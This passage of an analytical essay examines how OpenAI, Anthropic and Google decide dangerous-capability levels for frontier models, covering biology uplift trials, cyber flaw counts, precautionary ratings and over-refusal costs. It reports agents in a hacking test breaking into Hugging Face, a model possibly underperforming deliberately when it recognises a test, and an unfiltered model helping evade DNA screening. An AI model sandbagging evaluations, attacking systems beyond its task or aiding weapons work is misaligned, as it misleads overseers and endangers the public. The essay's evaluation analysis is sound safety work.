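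If better advice had given all 60 people the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent of them had still succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The difference between bad advice and poor laboratory skill matters for the next trial, because a newer model can more easily give better advice than improve someone's manual skill. According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

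Some evidence also suggests that certain laboratory skills are easier to learn than people thought. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the internet-only group successfully grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

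The models' errors do not explain everything, however. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Participants also varied in how they used the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

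The laboratory results so far are for models from mid-2025. MATS's *Active Site*, a notice for a research fellowship, says the non-profit expects to have data from a new novice study in 2026. Until such results exist, a developer can't use the 2025 trial to argue that a model like Astra gives novices little help.

### Trials that end with a written plan

Developers can run a trial much faster if participants only have to write a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

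Anthropic reports average scores of 25 per cent for the internet-only group, 42 per cent for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for people with Claude Opus 4. The averages with Claude are about 1.7 and 2.5 times the internet-only average. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a better score didn't mean a plan would work.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Ho and Berg questioned the upper threshold because the control group scored 25 per cent, so an uplift of 5 times would require a score of 125 per cent. If scores can't exceed 100 per cent, the highest possible uplift with this control group was 4 times.

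Anthropic also gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, the AI group would have needed to score 105 per cent, which is also impossible. If it means the AI group's own score, 80 per cent would have been enough. That is only 3.2 times the control group's score, so the two thresholds would represent quite different amounts of help.

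Whether a model reaches a threshold set as a ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. With a control group that scored 15 per cent, the AI group could have reached a fivefold uplift by scoring 75. The same plans would have looked far less worrying beside a control group that scored 40, because the uplift would have been less than twofold. This is a good reason to report both groups' scores as well as the ratio, as Anthropic did.

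The measured ratio is also uncertain. Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points on the scores of both the Opus 4 and internet-only groups. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio for Opus 4 could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 3.6. This range includes the 2.8 mark, so the trial didn't clearly show whether the uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's standard. Anthropic said the result was too close to rule out the capability level.

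In 2026 Anthropic ran a more demanding written trial. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of critical failure, any of which would have made the procedure fail. Twelve people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

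The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, which had only six people. This is evidence of uplift from a 2026 model, but only for trained biologists working on paper. Anthropic says a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

### What it would take to validate a score

Medicine has a similar problem. It can take years to find out whether a heart drug helps patients live longer, so researchers would prefer to measure a marker that changes quickly, such as blood pressure. Before they can rely on a marker, they have to show that drugs that improve it also help patients live longer.

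A medical marker can predict who is at risk and still be a bad guide to whether a treatment helps. Heart attack patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

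Benchmarks could mislead developers in the same way. Models with higher troubleshooting scores may well be more helpful to novices on the whole, but a developer could train a model on similar questions and raise its score without making it more helpful. SecureBio wants researchers to look for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

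To find such a correlate, researchers need a score and a measured uplift for several models. A single trial can't provide this, however large. Suppose a model scores 45 per cent on a benchmark and raises novices' success rate from 6 to 9 per cent. Three explanations fit this result equally well, but they lead to very different predictions for a model that scores 60 per cent.

| How uplift might depend on the score | Gain at a score of 45% | Predicted gain at a score of 60% |
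|---|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to the score | 3 points | 4 points |
| It has levelled off, because novices' hands are now the limit | 3 points | 3 points |
| It jumps once the model makes few enough mistakes | 3 points | Perhaps 20 points |

A trial with 100,000 people would measure the three-point gain very precisely but would not show which explanation was right. SecureBio takes the possibility of a jump seriously because programmers suddenly found AI agents much more useful once the agents became good enough for real work.

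Even if there were more trials to compare, nobody could match the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues to the score of one model. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and they got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The trial is still useful as a measure of what a novice could do with the AI available that summer.

Anthropic's written trials allow a closer comparison between benchmark scores and trial results, because each group used one model and Anthropic also published benchmark scores. Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3. On two longer virology tasks, Mythos Preview was ahead by only two or three points. In the trials, Mythos Preview users had about a third fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6 users. All three measures favour Mythos Preview, but two models are too few to fit a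 reliable curve relating benchmark scores to trial results.

In an earlier trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 might have been more helpful, or its users might have benefited from spreading their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people. Researchers comparing several models should test them at the same time and under the same conditions.

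A proper laboratory validation would need many more people. If 6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, researchers need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 12 per cent. With five models and one internet-only group, that is about 2,100 people, nearly 14 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The cost should rise less steeply than the number of people, because METR says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward.

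Researchers could run trials with fewer participants if they measured how far each person got through the steps of a task instead of counting only those who finished. They should also include some older, weaker models, because they would learn little about how uplift changes with the score if all the models scored nearly the same. The best check would be to predict a new model's uplift from its score, publish the prediction and then run the trial.

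Researchers can learn more from finished trials by reusing their transcripts, which is cheaper than running new trials. SecureBio suggests finding the points where a model's bad advice misled participants, then testing newer models on the same problems. Active Site is considering a similar project to estimate how participants would have done with a different model, and would check the estimates against real results set aside for that purpose. It also hopes to use participants' records to build a simulated laboratory that could quickly test each new model.

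These methods can show that a newer model gives better advice, but concluding that a participant would have followed it and succeeded requires a further assumption. Someone who ignored a correct answer in 2025 might also ignore one in 2026. A simulation in which an AI agent plays the novice has the same limitation, because the agent may ask better questions than a real novice would.

METR proposes a laboratory trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. It acknowledges that this makes sense only if a developer can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one it has published for anyone to download. METR also warns that trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be substantially harder, which is a problem for testing whether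 a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

### Real flaws and a real intrusion

Cyber uplift trials should be easier to run than biological ones, because two groups of people can attack copies of the same simulated network, one group with a model and the other without. These trials would be most useful for definitions that refer to an attacker's skill, like Microsoft's and Amazon's, and less useful for OpenAI's Critical level.

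Researchers can also collect evidence from real software without waiting for an attack. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity, using GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber as High.

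These results avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. Nobody planted the flaws, the model could not have memorised the previously unknown ones from published reports, and Mozilla judged the severity of the Firefox flaws itself. Hundreds of new kernel flaws would also be hard to explain as a quirk of a test. The results therefore strongly support the claim that the model can help find and exploit zero-days in important software.

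The numbers are less informative about the rest of the Critical definition. OpenAI's researchers "used" the model and it "helped" develop the exploits, so the totals don't show how much it did without human intervention. The 588 new Linux flaws are all in one system, but the definition refers to many systems. A count of flaws also doesn't show how long the search took, how many false reports the model produced, or whether it could have used the flaws against a company without the security team noticing.

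The totals also don't show whether cyber benchmarks predict real discoveries. To test that, OpenAI would need to give GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber the same version of the same software, with equal computing budgets and human help. If GPT-6 Cyber started from a later version, GPT-5.6 Cyber would already have removed the easiest flaws. If GPT-6 Cyber found ten times as many flaws but scored only slightly higher on a benchmark, the benchmark would be a poor measure of the difference between the models.

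In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is a different sort of evidence because no simulated network can fully imitate a real company's systems. OpenAI did not rate any model as Critical until Astra on 1 September, so the models behind the agents were rated High or below, or had no rating yet.

The intrusion doesn't by itself show that a High rating was too low. OpenAI's definition of High includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, so a High model might be able to carry out roughly this kind of attack on one company. If a model rated below High had done it, that would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI had underestimated the model. Anyone arguing that the models were already Critical would need to show that they met that level's stricter conditions.

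A single incident is good evidence that models can do something under particular conditions, but it can't provide a success rate, because outsiders hear about the attack that worked and usually not about how many others failed or never began. This makes it a poor basis for estimating how often models would succeed elsewhere.

Incidents can show what models do when nobody has asked them to attack, which capability tests aren't designed to measure. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations had left the company less certain. That assessment concerns how its models might behave, so it could change even if their scores on hacking benchmarks did not.

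## Deciding the level when the evidence is mixed

Trials, incidents and benchmark scores often support different levels, and a developer still has to choose one before it releases a model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy assigned the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of applying the policy. In both companies, the people who decide also have a stake in releasing the model.

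### How sure a company has to be

A company could wait to assign a level until tests show that a model meets the level's definition. It could weigh all the evidence and assign the level if the model more likely than not meets the definition. Or it could apply the level's safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule the level out, which is called precautionary classification.

Suppose a committee estimates a 30 per cent chance that a model meets the definition. If "shown" means at least 90 per cent, "more likely than not" means over 50 per cent, and "ruled out" means below 5 per cent, the committee would add the safeguards only under the precautionary standard, which requires them unless the level is ruled out. The choice of standard would change the decision even though the committee's evidence and its assessment of that evidence stayed the same.

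In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but it gave no probability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was following the approach it had adopted for biology in 2025. Because of this doubt, it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, even though it had not yet settled the level.

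The precautionary standard gives a company a good reason to test its models properly, because a company that tests badly can rule out less and so has to apply more safeguards. If it only had to act on what tests had shown, bad testing would save it money. But outsiders learn very little about the model from a precautionary label, because a committee that sees a 10 per cent chance of High capability and one that sees an 85 per cent chance would both announce that they are treating the model as High.

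### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic could rule out the need for its ASL-3 protections for every model before Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4, and applied the protections without claiming that the model had passed the threshold. It ruled out the need for the next level up, and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections.

In Anthropic's planning trial, the uplift from Opus 4 was just within the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable. The trial was too small to establish that the uplift was acceptable, though a company applying its own limit mechanically could have ended its assessment there.

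Critics could reasonably object that nobody had shown that Opus 4 would help a beginner get further in a laboratory. They might add that it is hard to prove a company wrong if weak tests are enough to justify a precaution.

Anthropic claimed only that its tests no longer gave enough reassurance, and doubts about the quality of the tests strengthen that claim. The precaution was also fairly limited. Anthropic said the new protections should make Claude refuse only on a very narrow set of topics, and it called the measure provisional, which left room to relax the protections after further study. The same evidence would have been a much weaker argument for a drastic step, such as withholding the model altogether.

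### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and run code to finish long tasks. The company treated it as High in biology but acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
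|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | Above the average human score of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between the two expert baselines | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; experts' consensus answers, 80% |
| World-Class Biology, ten hard questions | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |
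| Seven experts' own attempts at risky tasks | About 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 | No control group |

The tacit-knowledge result depends entirely on which baseline OpenAI uses. All the models it tested beat the expert at the 80th percentile, and none of them matched the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI uses an 80th-percentile mark for its other three tests for High. If it had done the same here, ChatGPT agent would have passed, and so would its predecessors. (GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score of 63.33 per cent, more than a year later, would have been level with that expert.)

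SecureBio's outside assessment was also mixed. It found the agent roughly as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio picked ten questions from World-Class Biology, which tests expertise that only a few scientists have. The questions depend on searching the literature, and o3 usually got them wrong. If the agent had only o3's 15 per cent chance on each question, it would have got four or more right about 5 per cent of the time. That suggests a real improvement, although choosing questions that o3 had failed somewhat favours the agent.

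On two of SecureBio's other question sets, the agent did worse than o3. The product had apparently changed during testing and had begun to answer after a single short burst of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds, instead of searching and running code. An evaluator with only those results might have concluded that the agent was less capable than o3.

OpenAI considered its previous models already "on the cusp" of High. It based its decision on the argument that many improvements that each look minor could together take a model over the threshold. This fits the definition, which compares a model with the tools of 2021 rather than with the previous model.

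There is also a statistical reason to measure the total change across several releases. Suppose each of five releases raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by 2 percentage points, taking it from 10 to 20 per cent overall. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first increase, but only about 200 to have the same chance of detecting the whole increase. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a statistically significant difference.

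But this argument doesn't show where the threshold is. OpenAI's claim that earlier models were on the cusp was a judgement, and there was no new improvement on the virology questions. The seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse, gave mixed evidence. They saw substantial uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's wrong details could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI's definition of High concerns people with a basic technical background, who are less skilled than the people the experts thought the model helped most. The experts added that the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

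Later evidence partly supports the experts' doubts. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the trial with 153 novices and found that models from mid-2025 often gave participants incorrect advice. OpenAI's precaution may therefore have been unnecessary, though the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled novices' success. OpenAI had none of this evidence in July 2025, when the participants had not yet finished their laboratory work.

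### GPT-5 and the claim of a downgrade

OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month and again treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's internal findings. According to Business Today's summary of the story, OpenAI labelled GPT-5 "potentially high-risk" during safety tests in which people without advanced scientific training could get responses about biological hazards. After the release, some users asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users received step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

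An internal label of "potentially high-risk" is consistent with OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI had given GPT-5 a rating that calls for strong safeguards, and the answers that got through are mainly evidence of gaps in those safeguards.

The answers are weaker evidence that GPT-5 met the definition of High, because following instructions on a page is much easier than making them work. Very few people in the novice trial completed the core tasks, even though the AI group could use GPT-5 for part of the study. The Journal's findings may still worry someone who thinks the first attackers will be unusually capable or persistent, since a trial of typical novices provides little evidence about such people.

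The public record doesn't support the claim, made in some retellings, that OpenAI later quietly lowered GPT-5's rating. In September 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded that the precautionary wording was still on OpenAI's page and described the only changes as a reorganisation of links. In July 2026, OpenAI also treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology. The company could have changed an internal rating without changing the page, but a claim that it did would need separate evidence.

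### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, again as a precaution. Two months earlier, OpenAI had placed GPT-5.2 below High because it fell short on the company's hacking tests.

These decisions are hard to reconcile if "cannot rule out" is the standard for both. OpenAI had said that better tools or prompts could raise GPT-5.2's scores substantially. If so, the model's failures didn't rule out High either, and OpenAI should have taken the same precaution in December.

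In OpenAI's defence, a score far below a level is more reassuring than one just below it, even if both are lower bounds on capability. GPT-5.2 also did worse on two of the three tests than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had already released as below High, so treating GPT-5.2 as High as a precaution would have meant reclassifying the older model too. The awkwardness of doing that isn't evidence about what either model could do. The Preparedness Framework gives no figure for how close to a level a model must come before precaution applies, so it is difficult to tell whether OpenAI's standard or the models changed between December and February.

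Precautionary labels also spread quickly from one model to others. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. Once a company has failed to rule out a level for one model, it needs positive evidence to rule it out for the next, and saturated benchmarks rarely provide that.

### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

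Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). It wrote in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A model can greatly help a well-resourced group without helping it do anything new. The judgement about Mythos 5 is therefore consistent, even though such groups are the most likely to attempt a novel weapon. If a team of trained virologists could already make a known agent in a year, a model that cut this to six months would give them significant uplift. The same model might contribute almost nothing to designing an agent that nobody has made before, because that requires original ideas and good judgement about which to pursue.

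Whether the distinction between known and novel weapons is sound depends on how Anthropic measures the model's help. Suppose a well-resourced group has a 40 per cent chance of making a known weapon and a 2 per cent chance of making a novel one, and a model raises these to 60 and 3 per cent. In percentage points, the model helps a lot with the known weapon (20 points) and hardly at all with the novel one (1 point). As a ratio, it helps equally with both, multiplying each chance by 1.5. If the novel weapon would kill 50 times as many people, the 1-point increase would add more expected deaths than the 20-point increase. Someone who cares about expected harm could therefore accept all of Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 and still want the stricter classification.

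Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold a month before publishing this judgement, so the judgement can't be compared directly with those about older models.

The evidence for and against CB-2 is also limited. In the protocol-writing trial, trained biologists still made several critical mistakes with help from the earlier Mythos Preview, which is a reason to doubt that the model could help an expert team complete a harder project. But the biologists were trying to recover a virus from synthetic DNA rather than design a new one, so the trial tested a skill that a CB-2 project would need without testing the originality that distinguishes CB-2.

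Whether Opus 5.5 is treated as CB-1 or CB-2 does not change the minimum protections. Both thresholds call for at least ASL-3, which a model treated as CB-1 already has. A finding that the model had crossed CB-2 would mainly affect what Anthropic thought it should add beyond that minimum.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and rated it High in biology. OpenAI had several new sources of evidence on whether the model was approaching Critical, and some suggested it was much closer than others did.

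| Tester | What the model had to do | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tests for High | Troubleshoot laboratory problems | Slightly worse |
| OpenAI, tests for Critical | Predict experimental results | Slightly better overall |
| Sequitur Research | Carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work alone | Large improvement reported |
| SecureBio | Answer questions on virology and on human pathogens | Slightly better |
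| SecureBio | Answer questions on molecular biology and on rare specialist knowledge | Worse |
| SecureBio | Evade the screening of DNA orders | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |
| Two experts in pandemic science | Come up with new biological threats | Weak, with no comparison given |

The report of a large improvement in Sequitur's test comes from thezvi. SecureBio described its own results as mixed changes, not "a distinct step change". The gain it measured on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points, is no bigger than the spread among the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that it tested, which scored between about 59 and 62 per cent. Those versions shared the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards, which is another reason not to give the gain much weight.

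The results are compatible if the model has become better at carrying out long projects without learning much more biology. Small gains in reliability at each step add up over a long task. In a simulated project with 40 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes without an error 30 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without an error 67 per cent of the time. Sequitur's test also let the model recover from mistakes, another skill that a question set doesn't measure.

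OpenAI's other claims about the model fit this explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain over GPT-6 Astra of 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work in a computer terminal, and of 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work. Companies naturally pick their best results for a launch announcement, but both gains are on long tasks, where Sequitur also found a gain.

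In a different test, the two pandemic experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas, according to a passage of OpenAI's system card that Turner quotes. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known biology into anything creative or new. OpenAI has not published the details because they could be dangerous, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

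A model that is weak at proposing goals can still be good at pursuing one that someone else supplies. In its protein-design research, OpenAI told the models where on a target a small protein should attach and how many coils or strands it should have. An internal model followed the instructions about structure almost perfectly. An expert with a dangerous idea might want that kind of help, and the Critical definition is partly about experts. The two scientists' verdict is therefore more reassuring about attackers with no ideas of their own than about experts who already have one.

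thezvi prefers a less comfortable explanation. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and he thinks the model probably sensed this and did less well than it could, whether or not it did so deliberately. If he is right, the flat scores on hazardous biology are too low, and the gains on ordinary science are a better guide to what the model can do. Sequitur's large improvement would fit as well, because its test used harmless organisms and might not have looked like a test of danger.

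SecureBio's results don't fit that pattern. The model improved on questions about dangerous human pathogens and got worse on general molecular biology, whereas a model that holds back on hazardous-looking subjects would be expected to do the opposite. These changes are too small to rule out that the model is holding back. Testers could check more directly with pairs of questions that require the same skill, one about a harmless organism and one that sounds dangerous. If GPT-6.2 Astra's scores dropped much more from the harmless questions to the dangerous-sounding ones than GPT-6 Astra's did, underperformance would become a serious explanation.

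OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical. Its system card lists Sequitur's and SecureBio's work under "additional informational assessments", separate from the tests it uses to assess the two levels. GPT-6 Astra had missed the marks on all four tests for Critical, and its successor made only a little net progress. Together with the experts' verdict on new ideas, these results are fairly good evidence that the model doesn't meet the half of the Critical definition about helping an expert develop a new threat.

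The other half of the definition covers a model that completes the whole process of making a threat without human involvement. The tests for Critical hardly measure this, but Sequitur's test does, and it is the only test with a large reported gain and no pass mark. A company that applied "cannot rule out" here, as it did to Astra's hacking abilities in August, would have to explain what rules out this half. It could say that the simulated facility was much better equipped than most attackers' would be, and that real laboratory work goes wrong in ways a simulation leaves out. These reasons are sensible, but they concern conditions outside the test, and no score supports them yet. thezvi doubts that the model deserves the Critical label in biology but isn't confident. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for Critical models in biology by working out four scenarios in detail.

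OpenAI's wording about the lower level has also become firmer. As a precaution, it decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as High. In the passage that thezvi quotes, it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, even though scores on the four tests for High had slipped a little. The new wording may only be shorthand. If OpenAI meant it literally, it must have relied on evidence other than those tests.

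### What each mistake costs

Setting the level too high burdens legitimate users. In Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president who oversees safety work, acknowledges that the extra measures for Astra may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work." OpenAI has had the same worry about biology, where filters strict enough to block every dangerous question would also block health researchers and other scientists.

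Even accurate filters annoy many scientists because harmful requests are rare. As a rough example, suppose users send a million biology requests and 100 of them come from people planning harm. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Roughly 99 of every 100 blocked requests would come from people doing nothing wrong.

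In cybersecurity, needless refusals can also make the public less safe, because defenders looking for flaws to fix ask the same questions as attackers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI concedes that tighter default limits make the new model less useful than the old one, even for permitted security work.

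Setting the level too low leaves out protections that may matter, but setting it correctly does not guarantee that the protections work. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off. Under those conditions, earlier models had refused every request in SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening, but this one refused only 2.1 per cent. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request throughout. In some cases, the early version without the filters replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, and a user could have applied that help to the original sequence. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

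The gap would have mattered if an attacker had got past the filters. Suppose the filters stop 99 per cent of harmful requests. If the model itself refuses 98 per cent of those that remain, 2 in 10,000 succeed. If it refuses 2.1 per cent, 98 in 10,000 succeed. (This assumes that the two layers fail independently, and a clever prompt might defeat both at once.)

Developers can wrongly block fewer requests from scientists by checking who is asking. OpenAI has trust-based access for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life sciences model, and limits the most permissive cyber version of GPT-6.2 Astra to a small, separately approved group. If approved users accounted for 80 per cent of the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests, the number would fall to 2,000. But approved users may work with the outer filters switched off, and an impostor or someone using a stolen account would then face only the model's own refusals,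 which SecureBio found almost missing in October.

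## Judging a developer's published decision

Unlike SecureBio and AISI, most people who want to judge a developer's decision can't test the model before its release. They must rely on the system card, the developer's framework and whatever outside testers choose to publish.

It makes more sense to begin with the capability level than with the scores, because a reader can't tell whether 60 per cent is high or low without knowing what the test was supposed to show.

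### Seven questions, in order

1. What is the exact wording of the level? Use the definition in the version of the framework that applied at the time, and note whether the developer claims that the model reached the level or only that it couldn't rule this out.
2. Who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources? If the developer doesn't name an attacker, try the evidence against both a novice and an expert.
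3. Which steps has nobody tested? Write out the steps of the threat model and cross off each one that a test covers.
4. Where did each pass mark come from? Look for the number of experts, their field, and whether the developer set the mark before it saw the results.
5. Did the tests bring out the model's full ability? Check the computing budget, the tools, the number of attempts, which safeguards were on and how the developer counted refusals.
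6. Which results point the other way? Outside testers' findings and disagreements inside the company are good places to look.
7. What result would have changed the decision?

Which of these questions matter most depends on what the developer decided. If it applied a level's safeguards as a precaution, a badly chosen pass mark does little harm, because the developer has already acted as though the model might have reached the level. If it placed the model below the level, untested steps and poor elicitation deserve most of the reader's attention, since either could hide a dangerous ability.

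### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the first users were trusted cyber defenders, who got a version without cyber guardrails. In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is 217 pages long, while the model card is 14.

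thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the main finding. Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its first level for cyberattacks, its first level for biological information, and a third level for stealth. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. The difficult word is "approaching", because a model can approach a level without reaching it. Like OpenAI's precautionary ratings, the sentence comes without a probability. Google's response is clearer, since it says it put safeguards in place because of these changes in capability.

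The summary also describes the cyber level more loosely than the definition Google was using in January 2026. In the summary, the level indicates a potential for "significant uplift" to people attempting high-impact attacks, while the January definition required enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could significantly help a handful of attackers without adding that much harm. Readers also need to check which version of the framework applies, because Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three versions between May 2024 and September 2025, and version 3.1 has followed.

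The threat model should connect clearly to the capability level. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google says it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. The Argon report has a section on threat models in both its biology and cyber chapters, before the assessment of each level. A reader should compare the threat models with the assessments line by line, because nobody may have tested a capability that appears only in the threat model.

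Google's biology level concerns information, so question sets are closer to its definition than to OpenAI's definition of High, which is about what novices can create. But Google's level also requires the potential for severe harm, so the dispute over whether novices would fail in the laboratory still matters.

For cyberattacks, Google's launch material included a test by the security company Wiz in which Argon probed live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the systems, finding flaws and producing evidence that they were real, which are the early steps of an attack. The result doesn't show whether Argon could stay hidden afterwards or do lasting damage, and a comparison between two Google models doesn't show how much either would help a human attacker.

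thezvi's main complaint is about the meaning of the numbers. He "often got scores and results" that he had no way to interpret, and he found the table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also accuses Google of choosing its comparisons, sometimes setting Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. His clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose Argon scored 70 on some safety test, Flash 65 and Pro 74. A chart with only Flash would show an improvement, and a chart with only Pro would show a decline. Readers can guard against this by looking up the missing model's score in its own report.

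The Argon report covers elicitation in a general section and again in the cyber chapter, and its biology chapter has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. This is a more serious problem where Google draws a reassuring conclusion from a low score than for the levels it already says it can't rule out.

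Both chapters also include independent outside testing, which is the first place to look for evidence against the developer's conclusion. A reader can judge that testing by whether the testers had the version without safeguards and for how long, because they are unlikely to uncover much in a week with a model that refuses hazardous questions.

The seventh question became pressing within a month. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that on 28 October Google announced a newer model, Carbon, which scored 71 per cent on CWE-bench, a test of repairing software flaws, compared with Argon's 68. Carbon also scored 54.8 per cent on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had strengthened its safeguards again. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Carbon is closer to the cyber level than Argon was. To judge that, they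 would need to know which result would lead Google to drop the word "approaching".

Google clearly explains what it did in response to its findings, and it covers threat models, elicitation and outside tests under separate headings. It is much less clear about how sure it was that Argon had reached either misuse level and, if thezvi is right, about what many of the scores mean. He is one reader, and not an especially hostile one. He considers the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far, but thinks decisions based on a holistic assessment depend on a company's good faith, since "no one is willing to commit to anything".

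### What reports contained in 2025

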